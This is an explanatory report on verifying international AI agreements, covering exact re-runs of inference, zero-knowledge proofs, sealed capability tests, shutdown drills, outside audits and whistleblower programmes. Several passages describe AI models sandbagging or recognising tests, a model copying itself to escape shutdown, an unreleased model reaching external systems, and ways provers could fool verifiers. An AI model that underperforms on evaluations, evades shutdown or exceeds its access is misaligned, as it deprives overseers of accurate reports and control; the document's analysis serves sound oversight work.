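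### Removing the noise

Badash and colleagues tried to eliminate the mismatch by imitating Nvidia's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor. Nvidia does not publish all the details, so they fed the chips numbers chosen to reveal the order of additions, the number of digits kept and the direction of rounding. Their simulator covers three generations of chips and reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices (grids of numbers) with every bit correct.

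The simulator is slow. It took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, over 100,000 times as long as an H100 would need at 40% utilisation. The researchers had also not yet built it into a complete AI model.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) did that for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The emulator reproduced one type of layer exactly for the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. In a test with 4,000 tokens, it also matched all 71 million intermediate values in the more complicated attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other.

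Cankaya also found that most of the apparent randomness in standard inference software comes from missing information. Repeated runs gave identical results if the Verifier knew the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the operator had divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra number per step.

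A Verifier who requires re-runs to match the declared answers exactly can use rounding errors as evidence. If an operator adds a secret request to a batch, the rounding errors in the declared answers usually change. Software like DeepSeek's, which gives the same answer at any batch size, makes re-runs easier but removes this evidence, so a Verifier might prefer software whose answers still vary with batch size.

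Cankaya estimated the computation needed to re-run 3,200 conversations of about 6,000 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Re-running that sample, which is the same size as in the gateway example, takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or less than three chip-hours on H100s. Emulation on ordinary processors would take about 30 large server processors a day, by Cankaya's figures.

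The processor estimate looks optimistic, because at Hawkeye's speed the same sample would take about 16,000 of the Apple processors a day to re-run. The real figure probably lies in between, since Badash and colleagues had not tried to make their simulator fast and a server processor is much more powerful. A government could afford even the higher figure, though using matching AI chips would be far more convenient.

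Neither emulator yet covers the full training process, which has more steps where the order of additions can vary. Developers can force a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Fixing the order is a bigger problem for one common way of splitting a larger model across chips, because the available settings reduce communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89%.

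### Showing that chips only served a model

An agreement might let data centres keep serving existing models but forbid them to train new ones. The operator would commit to the weights of each permitted model, then log every request and answer with its seed and batch size. A gateway like the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would hash the traffic so the operator could not rewrite the log. The Verifier would re-run a random sample in the trusted cluster. If the answers match, the declared model very probably produced them, and its weights did not change between samples.

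This does not rule out training on the same chips at other times, so the records also have to account for the chips' capacity. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to process each token, so an H100 at 40% utilisation can process about 2,000 tokens a second. If the records show an average of 1,500 tokens a second per chip, a quarter of that capacity is unexplained.

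Snapshots of memory could help show whether the gap came from inefficiency or from training. Shavit suggests the firmware could hash the weights on inference chips at random moments too. Those weights should match a declared model, while the weights of a model in training would not. A probe on the power cable, like the one Kimpson tested, could also flag training between declared jobs.

Scher and colleagues would also limit the speed of the links between chips, because chips exchange much more data in large training runs than in inference. Scher and Thiergart call such limits promising but see many drawbacks, and warn that a state could deliberately blur the line between training and inference. Reinforcement learning makes this easier, since much of the work is generating answers, which is inference. An operator could generate the answers with a declared model at a monitored site, where every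 record would match, and then use them to train a new model on hidden chips.

### Proofs without a trusted cluster

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the warhead check, would let the Prover do the work on its own computers and send the Verifier a short proof of the result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for a neural network:

1. The Prover commits to the weights.
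2. It states the result of each multiplication of matrices, which is a very long sum. In a procedure called sumcheck, the Verifier sends a random challenge and the Prover's answer reduces the claim to one about half as many terms. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total will almost certainly lead to a contradiction.
3. Some functions are awkward to express as sums. For these, the Prover shows that each input and output appear together in an agreed table.

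Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one is slow. The table gives the times reported for five systems. The hardware and settings differ, so only large differences in time are informative.

| System | What it proves | Model size, in weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A committed model processed a given text | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
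| DeepProve | A committed model generated a whole answer | 270 million | About 0.7 seconds per token |
| Attestable | A committed model generated an answer | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step used the declared data and weights | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model gets a stated score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |

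Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step. At that rate, chips that completed a training run in a month would need more than 80 years to prove it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving full training has an overhead of about 500,000 times.

Attestable's speed would be enough for a live chatbot, but a rival state could not yet rely on the system. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company's early benchmark covered a single text. By 12 August 2026, Attestable had not disclosed which proof method it used, so outsiders could not check it for flaws.

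Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so the Prover first converts the model to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the Verifier wants to know which operations the chips performed.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove a training run by testing only the finished model. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. Choosing the texts after the commitment prevents the developer from training the model to pass. The proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it does not show how much computing or which data went into the model.

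A faster approach is to commit to every intermediate value and let the Verifier open a few at random. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. Xia and colleagues measured only 34 to 48 seconds for zkLLM on the same model, so part of that gap reflects the test conditions, but commitment is still thousands of times faster. The drawbacks are that the check is only statistical and that each one shows the Verifier a small part of the weights.

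Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend random checks of this kind to frontier training. The developer would hash selected intermediate results during the run, while network taps recorded the traffic between servers. If the Verifier challenged a step, the developer would repeat it on its own chips and produce a zero-knowledge proof that sampled pieces of the calculation match the earlier hashes. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, excluding the proofs, and that a working demonstration is about three years away.

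The estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do. For the next few years, re-running samples is more realistic for frontier models.

### What a perfect match leaves open

A re-run tests only whether a declaration is true, so a harmful job can pass if it is declared accurately. If a developer declares code that trains a model to write malware, the cluster will produce the same model and report a match. Shavit therefore proposes that the cluster also run agreed programs to check the data, settings and finished model against the treaty's rules. Establishing whether the declared model is safe requires separate tests.

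Re-running training does not check whether data is labelled truthfully. A developer could describe a file as school chemistry when it contains instructions for making nerve agents, and the weights would still match because the re-run uses only the file's contents. A program inside the cluster could search for dangerous material, but it might miss material that the developer had translated or encoded. A human expert would be harder to fool, but would have to read data that the Prover wants to keep secret.

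Both sides must also trust the cluster. The Prover is handing over its most valuable files and needs to know that nothing will leak. If the cluster reports only pass or fail, 300 checks reveal at most 300 bits, far too little to steal a model. But this limit holds only if the machines have no hidden transmitter and nobody can carry off a drive. The Verifier needs to know that nobody has altered the cluster to pass every check.

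Re-running a job is harder when the original ran on chips from a rival's manufacturer. To repeat a job from a Huawei data centre, American inspectors would need either Huawei chips, which they may not trust, or an exact emulator. Hawkeye and Cankaya's emulator both cover only Nvidia chips. Cankaya expects the method to work for other manufacturers, and other researchers have analysed AMD's arithmetic in a similar way. With an emulator for Huawei chips, the two governments could build the cluster from ordinary processors bought at random on the open market, but the checks would be slower.

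## Checking safety tests and safeguards without exposing the model

A developer can declare every training run truthfully and still release a dangerous model. A rival government will therefore want to know whether the developer tested the model and kept the safeguards it promised. Ordinary safety testing would reveal too much, because the developer wants to hide the weights and the testers their questions. Someone who read a good set of questions about nerve agents, for example, would learn which steps are difficult.

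### Testing a secret model with secret questions

The trusted cluster that Shavit proposed for re-running training could also host a test in which each side keeps its secrets:

1. The Prover hands over hashes of the weights, the request filter and the standing instructions that the model receives in use. The Verifier hands over hashes of its questions and its marking program. From then on, neither side can change its files to suit the other's.
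2. Both sides load their files into the cluster, which has no outside connection, and the machines recalculate the hashes.
3. The model answers the questions and the marking program grades the answers. No person sees either.
4. An old model that anybody can download answers the same questions. Both governments already know roughly what it can do, so an absurd score would suggest faulty questions or rigged marking.
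5. The cluster releases only the agreed result, at a fixed time so that a delay cannot carry a message. Both sides then watch technicians destroy the drives.

The old model in step 4 is a weaker reference than the genuine warhead in the nuclear procedure, because it can show that the test works but not what a safe model looks like. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private. Keeping both the questions and the weights secret between two hostile states is harder.

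The result itself reveals almost nothing about the weights. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, so scores in ten subjects carry at most 67 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. But a single bit can be valuable if, for example, the Verifier's intelligence service knows of an unpublished flaw in a common router and includes a question to learn whether the rival's model can identify it. To limit this, the parties could require at least 200 questions behind each score and round the score to the nearest five points, so that one answer would change the published score only about one time in ten.

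Good testers try different instructions, give the model tools, and sometimes train a copy further to bring out hidden abilities. Bucknall and colleagues consider these elicitation methods particularly sensitive because a rival could use them to improve its own models. In their harmless example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

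The Verifier could load its elicitation methods into the cluster as sealed software. The Prover would then have to let a rival's program, which it could not inspect, run on its most valuable file, protected only by the closed room and the small size of the output.

### When the model recognises the test

A low score on a test of weapons knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it performed below its ability. The Beijing scientists had this problem in mind when they proposed a red line against models that mislead their regulators. The problem also came up when METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. According to an AI-written summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that models' awareness of being tested could weaken such assessments.

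Developers usually want high test scores, and Bucknall and colleagues note that test questions in the training data can inflate them. A treaty limiting dangerous capabilities would make scores even less reliable, because the Prover would want a low score and may train the model to do badly whenever a question looks like part of an inspection.

Verifiers could reduce the problem by examining ordinary use. If a gateway has hashed a data centre's traffic, the Verifier can pick real exchanges at random, and an agreed program inside the cluster can count how many broke the rules. Customers' conversations would stay private. When n random exchanges contain no violation, the Verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

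3 / n.

Three hundred exchanges without bad behavior put the rate of such behavior below 1%. Getting it below one in a million takes three million exchanges, and even that would not rule out a model that behaves badly only in a situation that has not yet arisen.

The Verifier can also compare test results with training records. If a model was trained with a hundred times as much compute as a public one but does worse on chemistry tests, the Verifier should ask why. The developer may have removed dangerous chemistry from the training data, or may have trained the model to underperform on the tests. Training a copy for longer inside the cluster could help to distinguish these cases, since the model should recover a hidden ability faster than it could learn a new one.

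### Is the tested model the one in use?

A Prover could submit a cautious model for testing and serve a different one. Outside evaluators already have this problem, because they can't confirm that a company serves the model they tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industry partners, lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that it produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Its developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Its total is more than ten times that of any model used with the proof systems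 compared earlier.

| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing a proof | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

Proving every reply would take about 72 times as much GPU capacity as serving the model normally. Random checks would take far less. At the reported speed, one H100 could produce proofs for 300 replies of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. If the Prover had used another model for 1% of replies, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The Prover must be unable to change its replies after learning which ones the Verifier will pick, which the gateway's hashes would ensure. Each model update would require a new commitment, but these take 39 minutes, which is no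 great burden even if updates are frequent.

Beijing would have reason to be wary of a verification tool from an American AI company. But Anthropic has published the code, so Chinese engineers could examine it and write their own checking program. The mathematical guarantees are incomplete because Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formally proved protocol and the running code all match. Pogorelec also notes that the software that produces the proofs has no formal checks.

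A proof about the weights also does not cover the rest of the product. The same model can be much more dangerous without its request filter, or with tools that let it operate other computers, so the Prover would have to commit to the whole product. The agreement would also have to cover models that a company or an army keeps for internal use, because a public chatbot can pass every check while a more capable model runs elsewhere. Inspectors have to account for the chips to find that model.

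### Which safeguards a rival can check

Capability tests are only one kind of safety measure, and the others vary widely in how much a foreign inspector could learn about them.

| Safety measure | Evidence a Verifier could obtain | How a Prover could cheat | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Score of a committed model in a trusted cluster | Train the model to hide an ability | High for which model took the test, moderate for the score |
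| Request filters | Responses to test requests from anonymous accounts | Switch the filter off for chosen customers | High for public services, low for internal use |
| Shutdown procedures | Timed drills on jobs picked at random | Keep some jobs outside the system | High for the equipment, low for the will to use it |
| Security of weights | Compliance with a shared standard, results of attempted break-ins | Protect one copy well and keep another elsewhere | Low |
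| Staffing and review rules | Dated documents and staff lists | Approve everything without reading it | Low |

Request filters are the easiest to test from outside. A Verifier can open ordinary accounts and send requests from an agreed list that the filter should block. If the filter blocks 300 out of 300, the failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%. But attackers will search for wording that gets through, and they need only one that works. To catch a Prover that exempts certain customers, the cluster could run the committed filter over a random sample of logged traffic and compare its decisions with what really happened.

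The security of model weights is hard to verify because the inspector would work for the state most likely to steal them. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights, and ways for a third party to check that the standards are met without seeing the weights. They warn that this work must not expose weaknesses in existing defences. States may need less verification here, because Washington and Beijing already want to keep their best models from each other. The main worry is therefore that a careless company loses its weights to criminals.

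Rules on staffing and review produce many documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. A hash of such a document, handed over before the run, would prove that the document existed in time, but not that the reviewer had read it or felt free to object. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

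### OpenAI's 35-second claim

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has gone online. For research jobs, a halt order stops the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

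The claim is unusually precise, which makes it a good test case. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe it based only on the announcement. OpenAI could publish records of past drills, but it controls both those records and the clock used to time the drills.

Surprise drills would be much more convincing. Inspectors would pick a running job at random from the declared list, and OpenAI's own staff would give the order to stop it, because neither government will want a rival to control the shutdown. The inspectors would then time the halt with their own instruments. Power meters on the racks would show whether the chips had gone idle, while monitoring only the traffic leaving the building could miss AI agents still exchanging messages inside it.

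Sixty successful drills would give 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 5% of declared jobs. If each drill took up an hour on 10,000 chips, all sixty would use 0.7% of those chips' time in a year. Inspectors could also test the automatic stop by connecting a dummy machine that imitates the outside internet and letting a job reach it.

Several things would remain uncertain. A job missing from the declared list may also be outside the shutdown system. The model has no reason to resist in a drill, but in an emergency it might already have copied itself elsewhere. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff have up to 30 minutes to clear an alert before the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At 2,000 tokens a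 second, a single chip produces 70,000 tokens in 35 seconds, about as much text as a short novel, and 3.6 million in 30 minutes.

Drills can't show whether managers would give the order if it meant falling behind a competitor, but past behaviour is some guide. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test, eWeek reported. Foreign governments had to take the company's word for that pause, but they could have confirmed it if power meters had been in place.

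### What METR saw at Anthropic

The fullest recent example of outside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

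METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

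The terms did protect METR's independence in one respect, by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. International inspectors could use the same rule, so that governments would know which conclusions relied on withheld data and had to be taken on trust.

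Inside access also let METR see what a public summary had left out. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, in which the company's best estimate was just below double and it considered a higher figure plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would have thought the company was further from a doubling than it was.

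METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier that year, in May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but found its evidence inadequate, and discovered that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

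This is a good record for METR, but most of it would not reassure Beijing. METR is an American organisation that worked by invitation, and Chinese officials could neither choose its staff nor see its evidence. The information that Anthropic cut to keep it from competitors is also what a Chinese laboratory would most want.

A trusted cluster could calculate an agreed index from the private data and release only the result, but the parties would first have to settle the method. METR estimated the speed-up in Anthropic's index of test scores at 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a treaty set the limit at a doubling, whether the company had broken it would depend on the method used.

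### Can domestic audits reassure a rival?

Several governments are building systems to check their own companies. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules, according to *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

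Analysts disagree somewhat over how much verification California's SB 53 contains. The Carnegie writers stress the powers it gives government bodies to check companies' claims. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to check them, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. ARI had reason to stress the law's gaps because it was arguing against making SB 53 the national rule. But the Carnegie writers, who are sympathetic to the law, also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

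Professional audits may fill part of the gap. OpenAI supports two more California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

The US government also tests models itself. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But it has kept its evaluation framework private, which has annoyed smaller American laboratories, as Nolan (2026) reported in August. If American officials told Beijing that a model had passed, Chinese officials would not know what the tests required.

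Domestic checks of this kind can catch a company that deceives its own government. But a rival state worries at least as much that the government and the company are cheating together. An American auditor would have no authority to inspect a secret military project, and a Chinese auditor who exposed one would probably go to prison.

Audits would still save a foreign Verifier a lot of work. They create dated records, and employees who falsify them may face penalties at home. A foreign Verifier could choose 20 of a country's 200 safety audits and repeat their tests in a trusted cluster, much as American inspectors in Hong Kong chose which company audits to examine. If 20 of the 200 audits were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one false audit about 89% of the time.

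### What rivals can safely share

None of these checks will work if the two sides first see each other's methods at the inspection. Bucknall and colleagues looked at which kinds of safety research geopolitical rivals could share, and whether the work would make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
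|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a run used | Hidden backdoors, or exposure of hardware secrets | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Common definitions of an AI incident | States bend the standards to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared research cluster | A partner misuses or tampers with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for cyberattack skills | Exposure of elicitation methods and security secrets | More challenging |

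Verification research is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it mostly helps confirm facts that one side has already declared, so it gives little help to anyone building a better model. A partner might still plant a backdoor in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

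Evaluations are riskier because a precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability measure their progress. But the risk depends on the subject. Rivals could work together on tests for false or biased answers without revealing anything about weapons. General testing software also seems fairly safe to share. Britain and Singapore have both released some, which an international network of AI safety institutes used in a joint exercise.

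These are the researchers' own judgements from April 2025, and none of the researchers lists a Chinese institution. Chinese experts might rank the dangers differently, especially for verification hardware that comes mostly from American companies.

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also argue that governments will trust a verification tool more if their own engineers helped develop it, and that joint work makes the tool easier to fit to both countries' equipment.

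The two governments could begin by each testing a model that anyone can download, using the same public questions, and comparing results. If American testers scored it at 62 and Chinese testers at 54, they could find out why before testing a secret model, when a similar gap might lead to an accusation of cheating. The 1988 nuclear test measurements served much the same purpose. Bessent has said that the dialogue between Washington and Beijing will include sharing methods for testing models, but the United States would first have to decide how much of its own framework to show China.

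## Whistleblowers, interviews and checks on research

Trusted clusters and network taps need years of engineering, but people working on a forbidden project already know about it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready in under a year. There would be many people to ask, since Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini.

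Those lists leave out many people who might notice a violation. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants, and tampering with monitoring equipment requires additional accomplices. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that changing the design of an existing chip normally requires several layers of approval, which means many of the manufacturer's staff would know about a late change that added a backdoor.

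### What an informant needs

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people report wrongdoing and what happens to them. At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, mostly American, so they exclude people who stayed silent. Even among those who spoke up, more than 40% had feared retaliation.

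An informant first needs a safe way to make contact. Encrypted messages are little use to someone whose computer is compromised or who works in front of a camera, so Baker and colleagues propose regular visits in person:

1. The Verifier runs an office near the Prover's site and controls its security.
2. The Prover sends relevant employees there from time to time. All visits last equally long, so that nobody can tell who reported something.
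3. Each employee reads the Prover's declarations about their own work on a computer. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen.
4. The employee tells the Verifier in private whether the declarations are true. The two sides agree beforehand what the Verifier may ask, which protects trade secrets.

The third step helps because employees may not realise that they have seen a violation. An engineer who spent March training a chemistry model might not suspect anything until they see that the declaration for March lists only a translation model. The Prover could leave employees who might report violations off the list, or send impostors. However, the Verifier can check the list against published papers and social media, and each impostor is another person who might reveal the deception.

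Informants also need legal protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered Kokotajlo little help. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would forbid employers to punish staff who report breaches of federal law in AI development, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models.

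Paying whistleblowers can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their information brings in, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. In one case described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million over its misuse of customers' funds. A treaty violation might produce no fine to share, so governments would have to set the reward themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that a state may see such rewards as paying its citizens to defect. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed reports.

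### When the informant's own government is cheating

The American bill deals with discrimination at work, so it would do little for an American prosecuted for telling Chinese inspectors about a secret government project. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about one would be in at least as much danger. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore makes mistreating an informant itself a violation, cancels any confidentiality contract that forbids a report, and requires governments to offer asylum and safe travel documents. It also protects relatives, since a government could otherwise punish the family of an informant who escapes. A 1992 American law provides some precedent, as it set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

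The draft requires the international inspectorate to protect informants' identities, but also to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Read literally, the second requirement would send a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese project to the government running it. Even without a name, the details might identify the engineer. An exception for informants' reports would solve this problem, although each government would then have to accept not seeing some of the accusations the inspectorate holds.

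The number of insiders makes a large difference. If each of 200 insiders has an independent 1% chance of reporting within a year, the formula for random checks of training segments gives a chance of about 87% that at least one will report, which is above the two-thirds that deterred cheating in the earlier example. With 20 insiders, the chance is about 18%. Reports may also come too late, because a large training run can finish in less than three months. Over three months, the chance of a report from 200 insiders is only about 40%. In the cases that Beri and Baker studied, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted around three years.

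The formula assumes that each person's silence is independent of the others'. A state can undermine that assumption by housing the whole team on a guarded site, or by punishing one person to frighten the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such pressure silences everybody, and that otherwise each insider has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 200 people falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50%.

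### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report one. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If one interviewer can see two people a day for 200 days a year, 13 interviewers could question all the staff annually.

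If inspectors can interview only some of the staff, it matters whom they choose. Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 work on a secret project and the Verifier picks 300 names at random. The sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 20. But if an interview exposes a liar only one time in ten, the chance of discovering the project is about 11%. Inspectors could do better by concentrating on people who have rare skills, or who have recently changed jobs or stopped publishing.

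Narrow factual questions are the most useful because inspectors can compare the answers. They might ask five members of a team separately which cluster they used in March, who approved the job and what went wrong with it, then check the answers against the declared records. Asking again six months later makes a false story harder to maintain, though a well-rehearsed team could still pass. Honest people forget things, so a contradiction is a reason to look at the records rather than proof of a violation.

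It is difficult to decide who should be present at an interview. Scher and Thiergart want interviews to take place somewhere neutral, with guarantees of safety. The draft agreement would let the researcher's home state oversee them, to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. But an official sent to protect the researcher may also frighten them into silence. A recording that only a neutral body could open, after a complaint, might protect against both misconduct and intimidation.

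Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all staff to take polygraph tests, which measure bodily signs of stress, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose a test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. If 20 of 5,000 researchers were lying about working on a secret project, the test would flag 16 of them along with 498 innocent people.

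Scher would sponsor research into better lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it. Their case is stronger, because a government could use a reliable lie detector to screen the staff of its own secret project and remove anyone who was thinking of reporting it. The Verifier might then lose more informants to the technology than it found with it.

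### Why secret intelligence is hard to share

Intelligence services can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on their tips to find undeclared nuclear sites. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because cheap technical collection will come with a lot of disinformation and noise. It also warns that the tools police have tried using to predict crime could help a state predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate.

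A government that learns of a violation this way may be unable to prove it to others. If it publishes an intercepted message, the other side learns which line to stop using, and publishing a document may identify the few people who had access to it. Allied services usually follow a "third party rule", under which a state that receives a secret cannot pass it on without the supplier's permission. If the evidence stays secret, other governments have to take the accusation on trust, even though it comes from a rival with its own reasons to make it.

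The United States damaged that trust in 2003, when it told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Much of the story came from an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and later admitted making it up. Genuine informants need asylum, but the offer of it also gives people a reason to lie.

Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries in an agreement could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. But each also has an interest in exaggerating, or in keeping quiet when an accusation would upset a trade deal. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than as proof of a violation. If inspectors then find 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, other countries can judge that evidence without knowing the source of the tip.

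### Checking a ban on research

Rules on research are the hardest to verify. A hidden data centre at least needs electricity, but a better training method can begin as a few lines of code tested on a handful of chips. Scher examined how governments could check such rules while leaving open what they should forbid. For a framework, Scher used the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would restrict four kinds of research:

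- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across many unmonitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, would remain legal. An international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. The boundary would cause constant arguments, since a method that halves the cost of training a medical model may do the same for a general one.

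Scher listed 28 mechanisms and ranked them informally by cost and benefit, but gave no probability that any would work. The table covers the most important mechanisms and a few weaker ones.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Scher's judgement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and intelligence services | Learning of secret projects from people and intercepted messages | Probably the most effective methods against secret projects, and well established | Small, loyal teams |
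| Review of training | Checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods | Especially valuable | Hidden chips |
| Classification of inference content | Software that scans requests, tool use and answers for forbidden research | Among the best for declared organisations | Disguised requests, and chips without the software |
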